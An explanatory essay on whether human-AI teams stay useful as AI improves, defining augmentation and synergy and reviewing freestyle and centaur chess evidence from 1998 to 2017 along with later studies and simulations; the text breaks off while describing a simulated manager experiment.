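# Do Human-AI Teams Last, or Do They Shed Their Human Members?

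## What would it mean for a human-AI team to last?

A hybrid team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that together produce a result neither side produces separately. A doctor who reads scans with a diagnostic program belongs to one, and so does a programmer who gives parts of a job to a coding system and reworks its output. Suppose the AI improves every few months while the person stays about as good as before. The team might keep her, or it might shed her, either because someone dismisses her or because she stays on with nothing left to do that affects the outcome. In chess, teams of a player and a computer for a time beat both people and computers playing alone, but they later lost that advantage. In other fields the question is open, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as keeping the person.

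### Augmentation and synergy

A team can look good or bad depending on what one compares it with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments, used two comparisons. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the team does better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone; *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) has the name "strong complementarity" for the same thing. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, write both as differences between scores. P stands for performance on some agreed measure, H for the human, A for the AI and H + A for the team:

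augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a person scores 60 on a task, the AI scores 80 and the two together score 75. Augmentation is 75 − 60 = 15, so the person has good reason to want the AI's help. Synergy is 75 − 80 = −5, so an employer who cares only about the score would do better to let the AI work alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment with a very similar result. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73% of the time, while people who saw the AI's predictions reached 69%. The experimenters kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same for a second task, classifying bird images. On that task, people alone reached 81% and the teams 90%, a synergy of nine points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the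 AI on it.

Whether a team's output justifies its existence depends only on synergy. Augmentation can keep rising after that justification is gone. For example, a weak chess player who copies every move of a strong program does far better than she would alone but adds nothing to the program's results. Yet researchers measure augmentation far more often. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, gathered 1,955 comparisons between teams and unaided people, but only 171 included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the AI would have done better without them.

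Both formulas also need separate scores for the person and the AI, which some tasks do not allow. The 2024 review left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, where a team may matter most. Ciancarini and Pareschi add the case of learning. If the outcome is what a student knows afterwards, there is no sensible score for the AI alone, so an experiment can establish augmentation at most.

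### Three periods

Synergy describes a team at one moment. *Cyborg Periods* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023), a post from the ACS research group, describes how a whole field changes as AI improves.

| Period | Who does best | Their examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | People clearly outperform AI, which at some point starts to help a little | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
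| Cyborg | Teams outperform both unaided people and AI alone | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI | AI outperforms people, and teams do about as well as AI alone | Chess, go, shogi |

The cyborg period, called the hybrid period from here on, is the time during which synergy is positive. In the AI period the human contribution is, in Kulveit and Hadshar's words, "negligible to negative", which covers both zero and negative synergy. A commenter under the post objected that a player with a chess program can never do worse than the program, because she can always play the program's move. That holds for a player who always does so, and her synergy is exactly zero, but it becomes negative when she replaces good moves with worse ones.

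In Kulveit and Hadshar's view, each field passes through the periods at its own time, so there are many transitions instead of one. They say global supply chains had been in the hybrid period for decades when most decisions at the top of organisations were still in the human period. They allow that the division into fields may be too coarse, since parts of a field can move at different speeds. They also allow that some fields may never reach the AI period, some may have a very short hybrid period, and others may skip the hybrid period entirely.

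The post gives no conditions for these exceptions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) derive some in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, using a mathematical model of a single decision. A person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, each using clues from a common pool. A better AI has more clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows her own reliability and the AI's, but she treats the AI's estimate as independent of hers and therefore counts the shared clues twice. Psychologists and economists have documented this habit, which they call correlation neglect.

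In this model the hybrid period is a range of AI capability between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the AI's advice does more harm than good, and above the upper one the AI does better alone. The width of the range depends on the overlap. Amin and colleagues plot cases in which the person's own information is as precise as the background knowledge with which she starts (precision here is one divided by the variance of the error). Their formulas then give these results:

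- With an overlap of 45%, the hybrid period begins with the first useful AI and lasts until the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the person.
- With an overlap of 67%, it begins when the AI is about 0.7 times as precise as the person and ends at about 1.1 times.
- With an overlap of 85%, there is no hybrid period, and the AI should take over as soon as it is more precise than the person.

A person who combined the two sources perfectly would always add something, so the hybrid period would never end. Amin and colleagues therefore mean that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep using it as badly as before. Training or a better interface could postpone it. However, the model leaves out the cost of the person's time, which makes the team look better than it is.

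### The budget test

Another comment under Kulveit and Hadshar's post takes cost into account, using the example of a project that has to divide a budget of 1,000 dollars between human labour and AI to get the best result. In the human period, all the money goes to people; the commenter's examples are sculpture and some areas of research. In the hybrid period, the best split gives some to each. In the AI period, all the money goes to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person makes the result worse, because the project loses capacity or because human input adds noise.

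Under the comment's definition, a field is in the hybrid period only if neither share would fall to zero even if its price changed tenfold. This rules out fields where people stay only because they are cheap at the moment, but it allows very lopsided splits. A research laboratory may spend most of its money on computing and still be in the hybrid period, so long as the remaining human share buys something that more computing would not.

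The budget test can give a different answer from synergy. Suppose a person adds two points to the AI's score, but her salary would buy enough extra computing to add five. Synergy is positive because the formula compares the team with the AI as it stands, but the best budget would not include her. A later commenter in the same thread applies this reasoning to correspondence chess, guessing that a large enough sum spent on hardware would already do more than the best human partner. The commenter would put the game in the AI period "for most practical purposes".

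The commenter admits that the test is still a rough measure. Sculptors and philosophers use AI for some of their business too, so someone has to define the core of the work before counting the money. The commenter expected transitions in most fields to be less sharp than in chess and proposed tracking the split over time, for instance between analysts and AI tools in quantitative trading.

The commenter left open whether one case belongs to the hybrid period or the AI period. In this case, people tell a well-aligned AI (one that does what its users want) what they prefer and react to what it produces, so they are still a very valuable part of the system. Suppose a couple commission a house from an AI that designs better than any architect. They draw nothing, but their wishes determine which design is a good one. If they can list those wishes beforehand, they look like ordinary customers,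 and the AI does the work alone. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some tasks no complete list exists at the start. People form the standard of success as they look at candidates, for example when they notice that cost hardly varies between the options and decide to care more about quality. On this view, the couple help to make the result. This also creates a difficulty for the synergy formula, since one cannot score the AI alone against a standard that does not exist yet.

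### Contribution, job and authority

So far "lasting" has meant that people keep improving the result, which covers only their contribution. A person can keep her job or her authority after she stops contributing, or lose either one while she still contributes.

People may lose their jobs before human work stops contributing to the team. If one reviewer can do the checking that used to take ten, human review still contributes, but nine people are out of work. An employer may also keep someone on after she has stopped contributing. She is then a nominal member, formally part of the team but with no effect on what it does. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against this arrangement in research, where a human could stay in the loop only "ceremonially".

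Authority is the power to decide, including the power to override the AI by replacing its choice with another. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a physician who relies on an AI's recommendation but must still review and authorise the treatment, because she is responsible for it. She could keep that power even if her review never improved a treatment. People can also contribute without holding authority. The defence analyst Paul Scharre expects teams of people and machines to outperform either alone in many military roles, partly because AI still struggles with unexpected situations and moral judgement. Sparrow and Henschke, in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, instead describe a future in which people continue to contribute to such teams while authority passes to the AI.

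How much people contribute also depends on their authority. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that when an AI is much better at a decision, a person who can override it has far more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, so the review's synergy figures describe what people add in that role. They might add more or less in another role.

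If people and AI systems keep needing each other to do their best work, both lose if they split, and conflicts may well be between rival hybrid teams rather than between humans and AIs. If the AI systems stop needing the people, that shared interest in staying together weakens, and it becomes easier to imagine humans and AIs on opposing sides. Kulveit and Hadshar think, however, that even a brief hybrid period could be decisive for what follows.

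### A boundary that moves

The three periods apply to a field as a whole. Ciancarini and Pareschi propose a finer distinction within a field, the "dynamic complementarity boundary". It separates tasks where combining a person and an AI yields positive synergy from those where the stronger of the two does at least as well alone. The boundary shifts with the relative skill of the person and the AI, how they divide the task, how their interaction is designed and how authority is distributed. A person's contribution may therefore move to another task when it disappears from one. In chess, as the programs grew stronger, skill at the board came to count for less and skill at choosing and tuning programs for more.

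This is a reasonable account of how a team might survive, but it could become an excuse. Whenever an AI takes over a task, someone can point to a higher one (setting the goals, picking the tools, handling the exceptions) and say that the team has survived. The claim means something only if the higher task passes the same test as the lower one. For example, a person who selects programs must do better than a program that selects programs. Ciancarini and Pareschi present the boundary as an interpretation they added after the survey, and they have not yet classified studies by it.

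Changes in the people can move the boundary too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual claims with and without AI assistance. Between the first wave and the third, the raters' unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. The form of assistance that had helped most in earlier tests then produced no significant improvement, so in this case the AI's help had become unnecessary. Practice with an AI can also leave people less able to manage without it, which is why *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* recommends judging an arrangement both by what it achieves now and by the condition it leaves people in for the next task.

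## How did human-computer teams rise and decline in chess?

Chess has the longest record of contests between hybrid teams and machines. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov then proposed a form of the game he called advanced chess, in which players would work with computers instead of against them.

At the first event, in León, Spain, in June 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games with an hour each per game. Both had the engine Fritz 5 and the database program ChessBase 7.0, but they could look up past games only in the third and fourth games. The match ended 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the León events of 1999, 2000 and 2001, and Vladimir Kramnik won in 2002. Both sides were always strong grandmasters with the same equipment, and no engine played alone, so the León events could show which player worked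 better with an engine but not whether a grandmaster with an engine was better than the engine alone.

Freestyle chess made that comparison possible by letting people, engines and any mix of them enter the same tournament and play each other. Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer introduced it in August 2004 with a blitz tournament where anything was allowed.

### The PAL/CSS tournaments, 2005–2008

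The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for eight large freestyle tournaments, which the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele (CSS) ran on a server belonging to the chess software company ChessBase. Each had an open main stage followed by a final for the best entrants.

| Event | Winning handle | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2005 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, American amateurs |
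| 2nd, 2006 | Zorchamp | The sponsor of the Hydra chess machine, playing with Hydra |
| 3rd, 2006 | Rajlich | The team of Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka |
| 4th, 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, Czech Republic |
| 5th, 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician by training |
| 6th, 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich |
| 7th, 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams, England |
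| 8th, 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, Italy |

ZackS became the most famous of these winners. Cramton and Stephen had American ratings of 1685 and 1398, far below master level. They won the qualifier with 6 points from 7 games and the main tournament with 6½ from 8. In the final, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2½ to 1½, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and four engines. Stephen, a statistician, said during the event that they balanced statistics from a database of games with the engines' advice, and that his main qualification was more than 10,000 engine games on the server. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them. Kasparov denied this, and later used their win to argue for the value of a good working process.

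Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware that many considered the strongest in the world, did badly in the same tournament. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that a 16-processor version playing without any human involvement scored 3½ out of 8, while a 32-processor version with human help scored 4. The half-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of human help, because the second machine also had twice as many processors and ran software that the team had installed two days earlier and not fully tested.

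Hydra also lost a correspondence match that year to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, who won two games and drew a third over many months. Nickel's highest rating in ordinary chess is 2128, so skill at the board is unlikely to explain his win. Correspondence players have days for each move and can focus a long analysis on the lines that seem to matter. Three games are a very small sample, however.

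The number of PAL/CSS events won by centaurs is seven or eight, depending on how one classifies Zorchamp, a 2006 champion. Lists of winners often give Zorchamp simply as Hydra, the machine that had played alone under that handle in 2005. But Nickel, who played in the 2006 final, wrote in *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18* that Zorchamp "played as a centaur". He described an experienced computer-chess player who made his own opening books (stored sequences of first moves) and did not rely completely on Hydra. However, Nickel presented Zorchamp's role as a critical user of several engines partly as something one "must assume", and no record separates the person's choices from the machine's. Some accounts credit centaurs with all eight wins, but it is more accurate to count seven by centaurs and one by a probable centaur.

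Engines playing alone did well in the same tournaments. Vigi Varkey won the main stage of the second event with 7½ out of 8 by letting Rybka choose every move. Nickel reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Rajlich's team finished second in the final and an unassisted Rybka finished third. Rajlich's team, which included two international masters and a grandmaster, was the only entrant to go undefeated through all 15 games.

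These results owed much to the time limit. Each side had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and several human teams ran short of time. One Czech team had to co-ordinate four people and six computers. For the third event the organisers raised the limit to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move so that people could play a more constructive part. The human contribution therefore depended on how much time the organisers allowed.

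The tournament format also affected results. In the sixth event, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control played on its own and finished first of 112 entrants in the main tournament (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then came only sixth in the ten-player final, which Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Nickel later explained such reversals by noting that players in an all-play-all final know their opponents in advance and can prepare for them, whereas players in an open tournament learn whom they will meet at short notice. An engine with a fixed opening book is easy to prepare for. Part of the centaurs' advantage therefore came from work that people did before the game.

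### Regan's study of the moves

Tournament standings rest on few games, and a lucky pairing can decide a place. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead. In 2013 he published *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a new version of a study from 2010. He had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse the games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments, the León events, computer championships, engine matches and correspondence championships, 4,374 performances in all. Each performance had to contain at least 100 moves. He ranked them by three measures:

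- Move-matching is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is the average amount that a move loses in Stockfish's judgement. If the best move leaves a player half a pawn ahead and she plays one that leaves her 0.3 of a pawn ahead, the error is 0.2.
- Scaled error is the same figure adjusted for how lopsided the position is, because people make noticeably larger raw errors once one side is ahead by even half a pawn.

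For the two error measures he dropped positions in which one side was ahead by more than three pawns.

The main comparison was between 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone. Of the computer performances, 425 came from international computer competitions of 2005–2008. The other 424 came from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines, which Regan cut into ten-game pieces to make them comparable with tournaments. Since the two groups were almost the same size, freestyle performances would have held about half of the top places if both groups had played equally well. Ranked by move-matching, they held 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by raw and scaled error, they held slightly less than half of the top places.

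Regan traced the weaker result to the CEGT matches, which had much lower error than the other computer events of those years. The CEGT matches also allowed more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, compared with 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move in the freestyle games he described. The longer thinking time may explain part of the engines' low error.

Regan acknowledged weaknesses in his method. His 2010 version judged moves with Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so they might have scored well only because their engine was related to the judge. Using Stockfish 4 removed most of that problem, since only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed in 2005–2008. His analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds a move on a single processor thread, far less than the players had. He argued that it could still measure their play, much as a net can measure the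 density of particles smaller than its holes. He also ran a comparison that included computer programs from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event, which put freestyle at an unfair disadvantage. Freestyle still led on move-matching and came near parity on error.

The study is also limited because its freestyle group included engines playing alone, such as Mission Control and Varkey's Rybka, and the tournaments did not equalise hardware. Agreement with a later engine is also an imperfect sign of strength. A team that consults several programs and plays the move they agree on will often match Stockfish, but it can still lose games through an occasional large mistake. The study is good evidence that freestyle entrants found more of the moves a stronger engine would later prefer, but much weaker evidence that they made fewer or smaller errors.

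### A narrower edge in 2014

In July 2009 Riccio beat a cluster of 55 computers run by the Rybka team, so a person could still overcome a large difference in hardware. The best direct evidence from later years is the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 invited players each played all the others. They had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before every round, they could decide whether to play as centaurs, choosing the moves themselves, or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, two always let an engine play, and the rest switched.

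In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported the results between the two groups after 18 of the 29 rounds. The percentages below are calculated from his counts. Cryptic was a private engine that two participants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with 16 or 20 cores per processor, while the most common machine in the tournament had four or six cores.

| Centaurs against engines | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaurs' score |
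|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 games | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% |
| Centaur with White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Centaur with Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |
| Against Cryptic | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50.0% |
| Against all other engines | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58.3% |

The centaurs' total score overstates their lead because they had White, which moves first and has an advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. Averaging their scores with White and with Black gives 54.4%, which corresponds to a lead of about 30 points on the Elo scale that chess uses for ratings. The lead could also be due to chance. If the two groups had been equally strong, a gap at least as wide as 24 wins to 13, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten.

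The centaurs had no lead against Cryptic. Thirty games are too few to prove the two sides equal, and Cryptic may simply have been a better program. But the result is what we would expect if enough hardware could make up for what the person added. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there.

The tournament also showed what a person could still contribute. Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, who finished second, had noticed that engines playing automatically were predictable. He saw one lose with the French Defence and prepared a variation of that opening for a later round against it, according to InfinityChess' *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*.

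In another game Erdogan Günes overlooked a winning queen check because he trusted several engines that rated it as no better than a draw, and he played into an equal endgame. In later tests on a four-core machine, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning idea when left alone, but began to show the win within about half a minute when someone entered the check and the obvious replies by hand. Houdini, another engine, took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above other moves. Günes did not suspect that the check was good, but a player who did could have confirmed it much sooner by entering it than by leaving the engine to find it.

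Anson Williams and his helpers won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points from 29 games, one point ahead of Alcala (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Most of the top finishers were experienced centaurs, as in the PAL/CSS finals.

### An engine in first place

Three years later, an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a tournament with $20,000 in prizes that ran from April 21 to May 20, 2017. The best centaur, a German playing under the handle Thomas A. Anderson, came third. The margin was tiny, and Anderson complained in a discussion thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, that only the tie-break had left him in third place. Even so, people often cite this result as the end of centaur chess.

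The most detailed figures come from Ozymandias, a participant who played mostly with an engine. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives performance ratings that Ozymandias calculated after about 20 rounds, leaving out forfeits and adjusting games that a mouse slip or a lost connection had decided. Zor had 2600, the next engine 2594 and the three leading centaurs 2589, 2588 and 2587. With an 11-point lead over the top centaur, Zor should score about 51.6% against it. Zor had also been lucky early in the tournament, when it met two opponents rated more than 200 points below it and the second repeated the first one's losing moves up to move 26.

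The standings show that centaurs no longer had a measurable lead over engines, but not that engines had become better. The players largely agreed. Ozymandias thought that a centaur was still slightly better than an engine, but that the choice between them had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

Patrik Schoupal, who had played in these events since 2006 and was among the leading centaurs in 2017, went further in the same thread. He wrote that people could no longer suggest anything the engines had not already found, and that he might stop playing because the joy had gone. Jef Kaan, a correspondence player who also took part, disagreed. He said that Stockfish still had positional weaknesses, and that when the engines rated several moves about equally, he could sometimes sense that an aggressive one would lead to a successful attack.

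Thomas Zipproth, author of the opening book Cerebellum, said that from about the end of 2015 he could solve almost every problem position by calculating further and adding the new lines to his book. The exceptions were very closed positions, fortresses (in which the weaker side cannot be broken down) and a few endgames. In his view, most wins in the 2017 tournament came from mistakes in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants, some of whom played mainly as centaurs.

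By his account, the engines that played automatically used opening books that people had selected and tuned, so an engine's win in these results could still reflect a good deal of human work. That part of the human contribution was also shrinking, as computers calculated more of the lines in the books.

### Correspondence chess and the trouble with draws

If people can still improve on engines anywhere, it is probably in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) does not forbid engines, although Regan noted that even finalists in its championships saw their use as a grey area. Players have days to think about each move, so they can compare several programs and follow a promising line for hours without the time trouble that hurt the freestyle teams.

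But draws had become a serious problem there too. Nickel published an article on "the draw problem" in correspondence chess in 2015, and Kaan said two years later that freestyle was going the same way. About 67% of games in the 2014 freestyle tournament were draws (72.5% when two centaurs met), compared with 89% in the 2017 freestyle figures. Ratings at the top of correspondence chess barely changed, as expected when most games between similar players are drawn. Riccio, one of the strongest players, was rated 2644 in April 2017 and 2640 in July 2020.

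Draws become more common because chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. Nelson Hernandez, a freestyle player, pointed out in the 2017 thread that if the starting position is a draw, a player can win only through an opponent's mistake. Once both sides have engines that almost never make a losing mistake, a person who finds better moves still gets half a point, the same as someone who copies the engine.

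A human partner can make a real contribution that is hard to detect in the results. Ozymandias guessed that the strongest freestyle entrants would lose about one game in 50. Suppose an engine alone loses at that rate, and a good human partner halves the number of fatal mistakes, cutting the rate to one in 100. In a match against the engine, the centaur would win 2% of the games, lose 1% and draw 97%, for a score of 50.5%. It would take about 1,200 games for that lead to stand out clearly from chance (twice the standard error). The whole 2017 tournament had 781 games, and most of them were not between a top centaur and a top engine.

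Near-universal draws are therefore consistent with humans contributing either nothing or a little. Either way, humans have little or no effect on the results, so synergy measured in points is close to zero, even if a finer measure of the moves would show a difference.

One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* suggested that chess will properly enter the AI period when correspondence games become so dull that nobody plays them. This tests whether players are still interested, but people may keep enjoying a game long after their own moves stop affecting its result. Mark Eldridge, another participant in the 2017 tournament, said he would continue with freestyle because it was so much fun.

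### Ratings and a fair test

It is tempting to settle the matter by comparing ratings. The server that hosted the later freestyle tournaments put its best centaur at 2755 for the years 2005–2013, while published ratings for Stockfish have exceeded 3500. This does not mean that the engine was 745 points stronger. An Elo rating predicts results only through differences between players in the same pool:

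expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool doesn't change any predicted result, so a pool's starting level is arbitrary. Ratings from separate pools can be compared only if enough players compete in both. In the 2017 figures, Zor rose from 2400 in Ozymandias' first list, after 12 rounds, to 2600 in his second, after about 20. Anderson rose from 2358 to 2589 between the same lists. Neither had become 200 points stronger, because the whole list had moved up.

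Differences in hardware also make it hard to compare centaurs with engines. Engine rating lists usually come from tournaments in which all programs run with the same hardware limits, as a reply under *Cyborg Periods* pointed out. Freestyle players used whatever they could afford. In 2014 most had two PCs for analysis, while Cryptic ran on a much larger machine. When a centaur with one computer loses to an engine with 40 cores, nobody can tell whether the person added nothing or the computer wasn't powerful enough. Likewise, a centaur with several computers may win because of the extra hardware rather than the person's contribution.

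A fair test would pit a team against its own equipment running alone. Both sides would need the same machines, engine versions, opening books and thinking time, and each would play every opening once with White and once with Black. Zipproth and others proposed starting games from set openings that lead to fewer draws, which would make a small difference easier to detect. This would measure synergy. Applying the budget test as well would require giving the engine extra hardware worth as much as the person's time.

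No freestyle tournament was designed this way, but the second 2017 list contains a rough approximation. Nine entrants played at least four games in each mode, presumably with much the same equipment. Four performed better as centaurs and five when the engine played alone. The average difference between the two modes, calculated from Ozymandias' figures, is almost exactly zero. This is weak evidence, because the players chose when to switch, each played few games, and the server had recorded some of the modes wrongly. But unlike the overall standings, it compares the same people with and without their own involvement.

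### When did the edge end?

The economist Tyler Cowen had seen similar results from Regan while writing *Average Is Over*, a book that used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work. By November 2013, he and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs over computers alone, and thought centaurs were unlikely to keep a significant one for much longer. Kasparov remained more confident, saying in an interview with Cowen published on May 10, 2017, that a centaur team with the right operator could still outperform the best machines. The Ultimate Challenge was under way at the time, and Zor won it ten days later.

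Cowen and Kasparov disagreed less than it seems, because Cowen was talking about the size of the advantage and Kasparov about whether a suitable person could still have one. The 2014 results support Cowen, since a lead of about 30 points had disappeared against the engine with the strongest hardware. They are also consistent with Kasparov's view, because the best human players still finished at the top. By 2017 the leading centaurs were level with the leading engines, and Kasparov's claim had become very difficult to confirm even if it was true.

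Another commenter under *Cyborg Periods* asked in 2023 for clear evidence that the human contribution in chess was negligible, and complained that people asserted this with misplaced confidence. The complaint is fair, because nobody ran a controlled test and the results don't establish that people add exactly nothing. The results support only the more limited claim that, at some point between about 2013 and 2017, the human contribution during play became too small to decide who won a tournament, and mouse slips, lost connections and lucky pairings began to matter more.

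On that dating, hybrid teams kept an advantage for roughly 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue beat the best human player. A human partner can therefore remain useful for some time after a machine surpasses every unaided person. In chess, though, the partner's usefulness depended on enough time, good preparation and engines with weaknesses to exploit, and those weaknesses were disappearing while the people stayed much the same.

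## What can a weaker human add to a stronger machine?

In most freestyle chess teams, the person was a weaker player than the engine she consulted. The best-known explanation of how she could still help is in Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay for the New York Review of Books. He credited the two amateurs behind ZackS, the 2005 winners, with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

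Only the win over the computer alone would count as synergy. The win over the grandmasters' teams means the amateurs were better partners for a machine, which could be true even if every team had done worse than an engine playing alone.

Kasparov credited the winners' success to how they worked, because they had less chess skill than some rivals and less computing power than others. He inferred this from the result without measuring anyone's process, and the final was so short that luck could also explain the win.

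Kasparov's own experience supports part of the claim. A month before he and Topalov drew their match at León, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games between two people are weak evidence, but they suggest that an engine can remove much of the difference between a very strong player and a slightly weaker one.

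### Chess skill and skill with engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested the idea on far more games. They collected the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, identified the players behind the handles, and kept those who belonged to FIDE, the international chess federation. They then added the same players' games in conventional tournaments since 2000. This gave them 112 players, with 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games in the main comparison. In the engine games, a person chose the program, adjusted its settings and prepared its databases, but the program made every move.

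For each format, they estimated how a player's ordinary chess rating affected the result, allowing for the opponent's rating, piece colour, the time limit and other factors.

- In conventional games, a rating one standard deviation higher (about 183 Elo points) raised the chance of winning by roughly 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by roughly 16.
- In centaur games, a higher rating had no measurable effect on winning and only a slight one on losing. Krakowski and colleagues put the reduction in losses at 0.01%, which appears to be the effect of a single rating point. Over 183 points it would come to about two percentage points.
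- In engine games, the person's rating had no measurable effect on either.

The engine's own rating made no measurable difference either. The engines in the sample were rated 3,155 on average, and anyone could download a leading program free or for about 60 dollars, so few players could have had a much better engine than their opponents for long. The result therefore does not show that a weak program would have done as well as a strong one.

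Results also became more alike, with draws rising from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Krakowski and colleagues used Stockfish 10 to identify unusually good and unusually bad moves. Centaur games had 42% as many unusually good moves as conventional games, and only 16% as many unusually bad ones. The engines seem to have helped mainly by preventing blunders, which are a large part of what separates a weak player from a strong one.

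Some people were still better at centaur chess than others. Krakowski and colleagues gave each player a second rating, based on earlier results in centaur or engine tournaments. A rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points, about a third of the effect of chess skill in conventional games. In engine games, the same difference did not help players win, but it reduced their chance of losing by a reported 8.4%.

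In centaur games, this skill with engines was unrelated to ordinary chess skill. In engine games, the relationship may have been negative, but the evidence was weak. Krakowski and colleagues also found background information on 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, just below the level that the US federation calls expert.

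The results support Kasparov's view that a strong player is not necessarily a better partner for an engine. The average rating in centaur events fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014, so the results could instead reflect the best players having stopped entering. But the findings were the same when Krakowski and colleagues looked only at 2005–2008, when more strong players took part.

It is less clear what the skill with engines consists of. The measure is based on past results, so it identifies people who tend to win but doesn't show what they do differently. The skill does not seem to be experience alone, since the number of centaur or engine games a player had played made no difference. People who had used a larger number of engines lost fewer centaur games, which fits the idea that knowing the programs helps. Krakowski and colleagues searched extensively but found no source explaining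 how people add value in engine tournaments. They suggest that players may keep their settings secret.

The engine figures are also fragile. All 122 games come from 2014–2016, and 77% were draws, so only about 28 had a winner. Krakowski and colleagues had engine ratings for just 74 of the games. When they analyzed only those games, the effect of skill with engines was no longer statistically significant, whether or not they included the ratings.

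The study's main problem as a test of synergy is that centaurs play only centaurs and engines play only engines. The study can therefore show which people do best with an engine, but not whether any of them do better than the engine alone. If every human in a centaur tournament made her engine's play slightly worse, the one who did the least damage would tend to win and look highly skilled.

A commenter in *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, proposed a more direct test, in which the set-up of Jon Edwards, who had won a final in high-level correspondence chess, would play an unmodified engine run by a novice. Edwards's results in that final could not settle whether humans still add value. According to the discussion, he won only two games, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent left the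 tournament.

### A manager choosing between two players

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulates a human-AI team with two chess programs, one of which stands in for the person. Such a simulation can compare the team with each of its members.

The human stand-in is Maia, a neural network that learned only from human games and is designed to play the move a person would. Shoresh and Loewenstein used a version rated about 1900, a strong amateur level. Maia matches more than half of people's moves, although a typical position offers over 30 legal moves. The machine is Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. Neither program looked ahead, so Leela was much weaker than in a tournament.

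The team plays against a version of the engine Stockfish as follows:

1. Maia and Leela each propose a move.
2. If they propose the same move, the team plays it.
3. If they disagree, a manager picks one of the two moves. The manager cannot play a third move.
4. Stockfish replies, and the process repeats until the game ends.

In a real centaur, the human player both forms her own opinion about the best move and judges whether to trust it or the engine's move. Here, Maia does the first job and the manager does the second.

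Shoresh and Loewenstein tried four kinds of manager. One chose at random. Another was a chess expert, a stronger version of Stockfish that picked whichever of the two moves it rated higher.

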